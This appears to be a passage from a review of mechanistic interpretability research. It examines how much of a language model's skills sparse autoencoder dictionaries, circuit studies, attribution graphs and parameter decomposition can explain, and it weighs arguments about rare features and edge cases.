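To see how complete the dictionaries were, the team looked for latents for every member of a known set. They gave the model a phrase that named the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

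Whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to how often its name appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

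Suppose a small museum comes up once in 100 million tokens. The largest dictionary has 12 million live latents, so it has about an even chance of finding a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens. The museum is about eight times rarer than that, so an even chance of finding it would take about 100 million live latents. If 65% of the latents died, as in the largest dictionary, the new dictionary would need about 290 million in total. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

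The training text must also grow in proportion to the number of features if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it. The team thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They estimated that finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet had taken.

If a dictionary learned features strictly in order of frequency, the cutoff for $N$ live latents would be the frequency of the $N$-th most common feature. A cutoff proportional to $1/N$ would then mean that the tail exponent $\alpha$ is near 0, a heavier tail than any of the three estimates in the coverage calculations. Templeton and colleagues speculated about a link to Zipf's law for the same reason. But the number of live latents varied only by a factor of 12, a short range for measuring a slope. The dictionaries'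 training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the test can't distinguish features that Sonnet barely learned from features that only the dictionaries missed.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

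### The steep end of the frequency curve

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and counted how often each latent was active in 100,000 new tokens. Through the middle ranks, frequency fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent between -1.00 and -1.20. If each latent were one skill, this would put $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.20. Frequency fell much faster among the least used latents.

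If a steeper tail were a property of the model itself, researchers would need to explain far fewer skills to reach the same coverage.

The small sample doesn't seem to explain the fall. In each dictionary, one latent in 256 was active on any given token. A rough calculation suggests that if the power law had continued to the last rank, the rarest latent would have been active 20 to 45 times in 100,000 tokens, often enough to be counted.

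Short training is a more likely cause of the steep fall in the frequency curve than limited dictionary size alone. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, in which a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times. If a dictionary were too small for all of a model's features but learned the most common ones perfectly, its frequency curve would follow the power law and then stop. A steep fall suggests instead that some latents never converged on a feature.

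*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an extreme case, a dictionary in which more than half of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder weights, and 95% of them were active at once on one input. Someone who looked only at the frequencies would have counted them as thousands of separate rare features. One possible explanation is that these latents were dying. Training mainly adjusts a latent when it is active, so a latent changes more slowly as it becomes rarer.

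The Sonnet results also suggest that the cutoff comes from the dictionary. As the dictionaries grew, the cutoff moved from about one in a million tokens to about one in 12 million. If the model's features ran out at some frequency, the cutoff should have stayed there. The model's features may still thin out faster at some lower frequency, as words do, but these dictionaries don't capture features rare enough to show it.

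### Whether rare latents come back in a second run

If a latent represents a real feature of the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it too, but often it doesn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

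Larger dictionaries tend to have a smaller share of latents with a match in a second run. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), that share was 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 latents, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. The largest dictionary also used twice as many latents per token, so size may not account for the whole drop.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, and varied only the seed. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

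Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction also did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for the difference in activity.

As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The type of autoencoder mattered more. An older design had almost no unstable latents, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89% with a similar number of active latents.

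Unstable latents can reflect real structure rather than noise. The unstable latents from one run lay mostly in the same part of activation space as those from another, though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, using 100 features in a 32-dimensional space with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Different runs found the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders had found the plane but divided it up differently in each run.

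Latents that don't recur across seeds contribute little to the loss reduction, so their instability hardly affects an estimate of how much loss a dictionary accounts for. It does affect a count of mechanisms, because the number of latents in a shared region depends partly on the seed.

None of these latents is very rare, though. A frequency of 0.18% is about one token in 560, while the Sonnet dictionaries have features for concepts thousands of times rarer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that frequent features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Nobody has shown how often a latent for a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would recur.

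Recurrence is still a useful check, because latents can have convincing explanations even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic explanations of those latents could score well, but few of the latents recurred.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Researchers often judge a dictionary by the share of loss it recovers. They compare the loss with the dictionary's reconstruction in place, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, with the original loss, $L$, and the loss under some baseline, $L_0$:

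$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}.$$

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that a model has a loss of 3 bits per token, which rises to 3.2 bits with the reconstruction. These are the scores with three possible baselines, using invented losses:

| Baseline | Loss under the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Set the activations to zero | 14 bits | 98.2% |
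| Guess each token from its overall frequency | 10 bits | 97.1% |
| Use a much smaller language model | 3.5 bits | 60% |

The reconstruction is equally good in every row. Setting the activations to zero is a common baseline, but it damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations and reported 98.2% on that baseline. They put the 98.2% figure in a footnote and preferred to state the result in terms of pretraining compute, saying that the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Only 7% of the dictionary's latents were dead.

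The compute measure is stricter because loss falls slowly as models grow. In the example above, suppose that developers needed ten times the compute to reduce the model's loss from 3.2 bits to 3. The lost 0.2 bits are 1.8% of the total under the zero baseline, but correspond to nine tenths of the training compute under the compute measure.

According to the quantization model, language models also learn the rarer skills in this part of training. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute, a model with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters and, in the simplest version of the theory, about a third of the skills. A score of 98.2% is therefore compatible with a loss as high as that of a model without the rarest two thirds of the skills. The test doesn't show that the dictionary lost those skills, because small errors in very common features could raise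 the loss by the same amount.

Even the 10% figure may overstate how much the dictionary explains. Gao and colleagues replaced activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and used passages of only 64 tokens. They also acknowledged that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet fit a single meaning.

They did test the explanations on GPT-2 small. They automatically generated a rule for each latent, based on short patterns of tokens, and rebuilt the layer using the rules instead of the latents' real activations. The resulting predictions were better than those from a model of adjacent token pairs, and they improved as the dictionaries grew. This test comes closer to measuring how much of a model the explanations cover, though the rules could capture only very simple patterns.

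### The dark matter argument

A dictionary always leaves some of the activations unexplained, and the remainder may be due to rare features that it hasn't yet found. Chris Olah argued in an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that there are an enormous number of such features. A dictionary with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

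Olah compared rare features to dark matter, since they could make up most of the network and still be almost invisible. He thought it might be "effectively impossible" to find features below some frequency unless dictionary learning became far more efficient. He noted that each one would matter less because it is used so seldom.

The argument's weak step is inferring features from knowledge. Claude's ability to answer a question about a coffee shop doesn't show that the shop has its own direction in the activations. Claude might identify the shop through a combination of more common features, as in the New York City example. The argument establishes that Claude knows many rare things, but Claude could represent them with far fewer separate features.

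Even if Olah is right about the number of features, rare ones may not make up most of the unexplained remainder. Suppose that there are 1.3 billion features and that the k-th most common is active on $1/k$ of tokens, in line with the cutoffs for Sonnet. The 13 million most common would contribute about 17 active features to an average token. The other 99% would add $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, which is about a fifth of all feature occurrences. But the Sonnet dictionaries had far more than 17 active latents per token. If the common features contribute close to 300, the 4.6 from rare features would be less than 2% of the total.

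The size of the remainder is therefore a poor measure of how many features are missing. There is also evidence that part of it would remain with a dictionary of any size. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fit much better when they included a constant error that doesn't shrink as latents are added. Their fitted formula implies that a dictionary with 16 million latents, 128 of them active at a time, leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained, and that an unlimited number of latents would still leave about 18%. That is a long extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, a larger dictionary would not remove most of the remainder. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise.

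*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. The paper uses "dark matter" for this unexplained variance, whereas Olah used it for the undiscovered features. Engels et al. subtracted a dictionary's reconstruction from each of about 247,000 Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 activation vectors to get an error vector, then tried to predict the error from the original activations with a linear formula.

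The errors were surprisingly predictable. The formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, which Engels and colleagues summarize as about half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and in most cases 70% to 95% of the variance in size could be explained.

A linear prediction of the error can't by itself rule out rare features. If a dictionary is missing features that each have their own direction, a linear formula may recover part of their contribution from the activations, so Engels and colleagues place undiscovered features in the predictable part of the error. They doubt that the unpredictable part consists of such features. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was similar, whereas it should have shrunk if larger dictionaries were finding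 the features behind it.

They checked this by training a new autoencoder on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences fit the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they don't show that it contains none.

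Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. On a simple view of rare features, a larger dictionary should improve sharply on the tokens that involve its new features and hardly at all elsewhere. But with about 60 latents active per token, finding one more rare feature might barely change the total error. The pattern is therefore better evidence that most of the error comes from something other than a few missing features than that rare features don't exist.

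The unpredictable error also matters to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So some of the model's performance depends on something that these dictionaries miss and that larger ones of the same kind may also miss. This makes the model harder to explain, but for a different reason than having too many rare features to list.

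### Why counting latents does not count features

Olah's estimate starts from a count of 13 million latents, which it treats as features. Larger dictionaries often divide one latent into several more specific ones, a process researchers call feature splitting. In the region that Templeton and colleagues examined, the smallest Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also contained latents for new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

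Only the earthquake latents clearly add to what the dictionary covers. The eleven San Francisco latents might be eleven features that the smallest dictionary had merged, or one feature that the largest had split. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues, who argued that latents aren't a natural unit of analysis because they change with the size of the dictionary.

Splitting can also make a common feature look like part of the tail. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens and a dictionary divides it equally among eleven latents, the frequency plot shows eleven latents that are each active on about 0.09% of tokens, and no common one. Splitting every feature into the same number of latents would shift the curve without changing its slope. But the latent-allocation model that Michaud and colleagues tested on artificial data predicts that common features get the most latents. That would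 flatten the curve, so the exponents $\alpha$ that Peter and Søgaard measured could be too low for the model's own features.

The number of live latents is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features found, because splitting one feature across several latents raises the count and a latent that covers several features lowers it. Calculating the share of distinct mechanisms explained also requires a total, and Templeton and colleagues said that they had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all.

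### Dictionaries for a single subject

The link between frequency and dictionary size suggests that we could find a particular rare concept with less compute by training a specialised dictionary on text where the concept is common. Suppose the small museum, which comes up once in 100 million tokens, is in San Francisco, and that text about the city makes up a thousandth of the corpus and contains every mention of the museum. The museum then comes up once in 100,000 tokens of that text. If the relation that Templeton and colleagues found also holds there, a dictionary with about 100,000 live latents would have an even chance of finding the museum, whereas a general dictionary would need about 100 million.

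Focusing on one subject reduces the number of live latents needed by a factor of 1,000. Covering the whole corpus this way would take a thousand such dictionaries with 100 million live latents in total, as many as the general dictionary needed. Each would also have to learn grammar and other common features again. A specialised dictionary can therefore help researchers who already know which rare skill they are looking for, but researchers can't choose the right text for a skill they don't suspect the model has.

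## How much circuit studies have explained

A dictionary lists what a model represents, but explaining a prediction also requires knowing how the model computed it. Circuit studies usually start with a single behaviour. Researchers find the components that produce it, propose what each one does, and test this by changing the components and checking whether the prediction changes as expected. A successful study covers more of the model when the behaviour is more common and the explanation is more complete.

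### Induction heads and indirect objects

Each attention block in a transformer contains several heads, which copy different information from earlier tokens. Induction heads continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a story has mentioned "Ottoline Marsh" and "Ottoline" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Marsh". In the simplest version, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

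Models use this skill constantly. Michaud and colleagues had to leave tokens that can be predicted with it out of their clustering because there were so many. Researchers have found heads that perform it in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Even so, the simple account may explain only a small part of what these heads do. Researchers in the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* guessed that replacing the heads with code that did only strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the heads' reduction in loss, compared with a baseline that replaces each head's output with its average.

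The rest may come from variants of the same skill. Some heads match a longer phrase instead of one token, choose between two earlier continuations, or handle a word that the tokenizer splits differently the second time. The estimate is rough, though one participant thought it was about right given earlier experiments. It measures how much of the heads' effect the account explains, not the heads' share of the whole model's loss reduction.

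A more successful case in the same discussion is a head in GPT-2 small that does copy suppression. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers its probability. Restricting the head to copy suppression preserved 77% of its effect on the loss over ordinary text. When researchers also limited the head's search to the information they thought it needed, the figure fell to between 30% and 40%. They had explained what the head does better than how it does it, and it is one of 144 heads in the model.

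Other studies deal with much narrower tasks. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, as in "After Priya and Tom left the office, Tom sent a message to", where the next word should be "Priya". The circuit detects that "Tom" has appeared twice and suppresses it, which leaves the other name. Researchers found that some of its attention heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position. According to *Input swap graphs*, such findings often took a lot of manual effort because researchers had to design alternative datasets and guess a component's likely role in advance.

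Even a perfect explanation of a circuit that handles one form of sentence would cover very little of the model if such sentences are rare. The explanation would be useful mainly as evidence that researchers can explain circuits at all, or as a source of methods and components that recur elsewhere.

### How Claude breaks lines

Line-breaking is a more useful test, because it is common in real text and researchers have studied it in detail. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have a line break every 80 characters or so. To predict the break, a model has to determine from tokens alone, without an image of the page, whether the next word will fit. Gradient clustering identified this skill in the smallest Pythia model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) then explained much of how a far more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts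 line breaks.

One example has a limit of 50 characters per line. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, although a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted.

Haiku first estimates how many characters the line already contains. Five heads in the first layer do most of this, and each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break. For example, a head might attend to the line break for the first five tokens of a line and afterwards to at most the ten most recent tokens. If it is attending to the line break, the line probably has about five tokens, or 20 characters at an average of four per token. If the line break is out of its range, the line has at least 15 tokens, or about 60 characters. The head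 then adjusts its estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. The sum of the five heads' outputs accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97%.

The model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve in activation space, which lies almost entirely within six dimensions. If the counts lay along a single straight line, it would be hard to tell 41 characters from 42 without enormous activations for the highest counts, while giving every count its own dimension would require 150 dimensions. In the dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used, ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts.

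A second set of features represents the width of earlier lines. To compare this width with the number of characters in the current line, the model uses what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. A boundary head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width of the document. A single head is not precise enough, because one of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model gets a more precise estimate by combining several heads with different offsets.

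Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long. On real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening in the model. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the character count, the loss rose substantially only on line breaks. When they replaced the count in the aluminum example with the average activations for a different count, the model changed its prediction to match.

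They also used the account to find inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a passage in files that list changes to computer code. Counting from there makes sense in those files. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model stopped favouring a line break. Most of the other two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The heads behind a very common skill are therefore also used for a rarer one, which someone who studied them only on ordinary prose would probably have missed.

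### What the explanation left out and what it cost

Gurnee and colleagues left several parts of the skill unexplained, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, how it handles uncertainty about its count, and how it deals with words made of several tokens. They relied on dictionary features for the steps that choose the next word. They also found that Haiku doesn't simply give the line break the probability of every word that is too long to fit, so the last step must be more complicated than the flat boundary suggests.

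The curve may also fit well only within the range researchers tested. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar test in which an idealised helix explained 69% of the variation in a base model's character-count activations for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The model may do something different on very long lines, or the idealised helix may be the wrong shape for them.

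Line-breaking is well suited to detailed study because the model does it reliably, the correct answer is easy to check, and researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Seven researchers still found it difficult to study. They first looked for the relevant quantities directly and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model keeps line width and character count separate. A dictionary of 10 million features gave them a starting point, but it contained dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The team could tell these apart only after testing them on artificial text with known line widths.

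Gurnee and colleagues say the geometric part of the analysis takes a lot of researcher time. They expect it to be harder for concepts that, unlike a character count, have no obvious numerical scale. They suggest that better automatic labels and AI agents could speed up the work.

Suppose a researcher could explain one skill a week, which is surely optimistic for work of this depth. The 500 skills that cover 90% of uses at a tail exponent of 0.34 would take about ten researcher-years. The 8.5 million skills needed for the billion-skill model at an exponent of 0.083 would take more than 160,000 researcher-years. Manual study could therefore cover most skill uses only if the tail is light.

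But some explanations can build on earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for other quantities with a natural order, and other researchers have found them for dates and colours. Anyone who understands how a model rotates one curve to compare it with another may recognise the same operation in a skill unrelated to line breaks.

### Attribution graphs

Gurnee and colleagues made progress on line-breaking only after they used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to produce these graphs for any prompt, so researchers no longer need to design a new method for each behaviour.

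The method builds a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. It uses these features to reproduce what the feed-forward blocks compute, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. For a given prompt, researchers can then trace how each active feature influences the others and the predicted token.

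The replacement model only approximates the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, the largest replacement model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of prompts. Errors can build up when the transcoder replaces every feed-forward block at once, which makes this a demanding test. But two models can agree on the most likely token for different reasons, so the test is lenient in that respect.

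Researchers usually study a modified version of the model that agrees with the original on every prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoder's reconstructions, from a local one, which adds back whatever the reconstructions missed on that prompt. The local model's agreement with the original is no evidence that the features explain the prediction, because the correction would supply a crucial computation the transcoder missed without explaining it.

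The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that a head carried information from one word to another but not why it attended where it did, which for many prompts is the main thing to explain. Anthropic's researchers later extended the method to cover this, and Gurnee and colleagues used the extension to find the boundary heads.

Anthropic's researchers said attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they called the share difficult to quantify. They said the examples they published were successes.

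The figure of a quarter is the method's success rate on prompts that interested its developers, which can be very different from the share of the model's skills it explains. Suppose a team tries 40 prompts and gets a satisfying graph for ten, of which four are about capital cities, three about addition and three about rhyme. The team has learned something about three skills, but it has no estimate of how often the model uses them or how many other skills the model has. Another ten successes on capital cities would raise the success rate without explaining any new skill.

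A random sample of tokens from ordinary text would give a better estimate, which could be higher or lower than a quarter. Ordinary text contains many easy predictions, such as the second half of a common phrase, as well as obscure ones that nobody would choose for a demonstration. Researchers would also need a stricter criterion than satisfying insight, since a graph can reveal an interesting step but leave most of the computation unexplained.

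### Taking a whole model apart

Another approach is to divide up a model's parameters instead of its activations. It doesn't require choosing a behaviour first, and it applies to attention blocks as well as feed-forward ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding.

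Each block stores its parameters in matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote each of the model's 24 matrices as a sum of subcomponents, very simple matrices that each respond to one direction in the input and write to one direction in the output. They trained the subcomponents so that the model needs as few as possible for any one token, and so that switching off the others, in any combination, leaves its predictions almost unchanged.

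They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the model used only 9,972. A typical token needed 205 of them, or about 2%. The next table shows how well the model performed with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
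| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones in full, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance for the token | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents add up to almost the whole model. The last two rows test whether a few of them are enough for each token. With so few, the model keeps only about a tenth of its training by this measure. This is similar to Gao and colleagues' 10% for one layer of GPT-4, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

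These figures measure how well the division works, not how much anyone has understood. To understand how the model makes its predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues traced a few by hand. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They found 150 subcomponents that mattered for this prediction and identified two main paths through them. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position, and the other predicts that a pronoun is likely to follow "lost". They didn't try to explain the other subcomponents in full.

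A second case, closing an angle bracket, involved 158 subcomponents. Even a complete explanation of both predictions would cover at most 308 subcomponents, or about 3% of those in use. Many more have automatic labels, and a language model could spot an example that didn't belong about as easily with subcomponents as with transcoder features. But a label such as "predicts emoticons and smiley faces" only describes when a subcomponent matters, and some labels missed important parts of that.

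The princess example also shows that a small circuit can look like a complete, simple explanation without being one. With a less strict method, Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of only six subcomponents that predicted "her" with probability 0.895, higher than the full model's. They then searched for the most damaging way to switch some of the other subcomponents back on, and the probability fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could produce the word, but they couldn't stop other parts of the model from producing a different one.

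Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the earlier work on circuits has this problem. It also affects how to read a result in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimated which part of a given size best approximates the whole model's output. In a variety of models, a small part, mostly early-layer components, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. This suggests that common predictions need little computation, but a part that reproduces an output may still leave out much of what the model does to produce it.

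The full decomposition has a milder version of the same weakness. A short search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions moderately, while a search 16 times longer made them useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to withstand every such attack, since some may exploit random interference, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. That threshold matters for coverage because explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of the whole model only if the parts each explanation leaves out are irrelevant to its prediction.

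The researchers also tried to use their understanding to change the model. Several subcomponents in the third layer are active almost exclusively at the start of an emoticon. The researchers rewrote the output direction of one of them, which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose the task because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Still, the edit shows that a skill outside the most common ones can have its own parts that researchers can find and alter.

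### What counts as one mechanism

Circuit studies have moved the count of mechanisms in both directions. Some skills that look like one mechanism turn out to be many.

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models add and subtract with a collection of partial heuristics rather than a single algorithm. Each heuristic responds to a pattern in the numbers and makes the answers that fit it more likely. For 28 + 36, one heuristic might make answers in the sixties more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 4. Together they single out 64.

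To add two numbers below 100, a model could in principle manage with 20 heuristics for the tens and ten for the last digit. Researchers would then have 30 things to explain instead of a single addition algorithm. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 possible sums, and each heuristic would be used much more often than any particular sum comes up. Real heuristics probably overlap and make mistakes, so a model is likely to need more than 30. Each answer would also be polygenic, meaning it depends on both kinds of heuristic, so explaining half of each kind would fully explain only a quarter of the answers.

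Researchers may not need a separate explanation for each fact a model recalls. If a model knows the capital, currency and main language of 190 countries, it could use 570 separate mechanisms, or one retrieval process that works on 570 stored facts. If each fact comes up once in 10 million tokens, each is very rare, but a shared retrieval process would be used about once in 17,500 tokens. Researchers who explained that process would know how the model answers all 570 questions.

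Predicting that a model will name Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso requires knowing which facts it has stored as well as how it retrieves them, and the stored facts have a long tail of their own. Whether those facts belong on the list of mechanisms depends on the purpose of the explanation. Understanding the retrieval process may be enough to explain why models make up answers, but finding out whether a model has learned a particular dangerous fact requires knowing what it has stored.

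The princess example also combines a shared process with specific contents. The part of the attention block that attends to the previous word is active on almost every token, and only the information it carries is specific to women. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared in the same positions. Counting the two predictions as separate skills would therefore count most of these subcomponents twice.

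The line-breaking study shows another way to shorten the list. Ten features for different ranges of the character count all describe one curve. A list of features can therefore be accurate and still make the model seem more complicated than it is. Gurnee and colleagues call this unnecessary detail a complexity tax.

Researchers sometimes can't tell how many mechanisms they have found, even after studying the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pairs of subcomponents that detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". One pair responds mainly to "it" and the other to both "it" and "there", but both pairs pass on similar information. They could be two mechanisms or one mechanism with some redundancy.

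Ideally, the number of components found in a model would depend on the model rather than on the size of the tool used to find them, and parameter decomposition offers some hope of this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, split their features when given larger dictionaries.

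If each subcomponent in use counted as a mechanism, this model would have one mechanism for every 2,800 parameters outside the embedding. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 360 million. No one has yet shown that the ratio holds in larger models. The count also excludes subcomponents that are active less than once in a million tokens, which would include those for the rarest skills. Each subcomponent lies within a single matrix, so most mechanisms will contain several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping them, but the size of the groups depends on a setting that they did not tune carefully.

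## Whether the rare remainder defeats the aim of understanding a model

How much the unexplained remainder matters depends on what people want to know about the model. Finding out why it started a new line requires understanding one skill, but finding out whether it would ever help someone hide a crime may require understanding all of its skills.

### The edge-case argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the pessimistic case. They wrote it soon after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The part of their argument that concerns rare cases can be put in four steps:

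1. People can use an explanation only if it is far smaller than the model. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind.
2. An explanation that short has to keep the general patterns and drop the exceptions.
3. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions, and they are often where risks arise.
4. An explanation that people can use will therefore leave out much of what matters for safety.

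Some past failures support step 2. In 2021, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons that handled one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In both cases the explanation fitted the examples it came from but missed others. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warned that looking for explanations can make learners overlook exceptions. His warning is about people, so it applies more to researchers than to networks.

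Step 1 is the weakest. Shrinking a terabyte to a kilobyte, a factor of a billion, would lose almost everything, but an explanation can also be a reference work that people consult without memorising it, as pharmacists do with drug interactions. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that if a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. That is true of an explanation that could replace the model, but one that only answers a question about the model can still be short. For example, an account of how a model retrieves facts can leave out the facts themselves.

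Understanding a common mechanism can also help researchers predict exceptions. For example, after researchers worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines, they used that explanation to find that inserting "@@" would disrupt the skill.

The edge-case argument is therefore weak against explanations of particular behaviours, but much stronger against claims about every possible input, such as a claim that a model will never give instructions for making a weapon. A single exception makes such a claim false, so an explanation that leaves out exceptions can't support it.

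In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly argue that guarantees about a critical system may need very precise explanations, while monitoring or steering a model might need much less precise ones. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to control the model. Researchers who use this approach don't have to list mechanisms, but they still have to deal with rare cases. A pattern that tracks honesty on ordinary prompts might fail on unusual ones, just as the explanation of the BERT neuron did.

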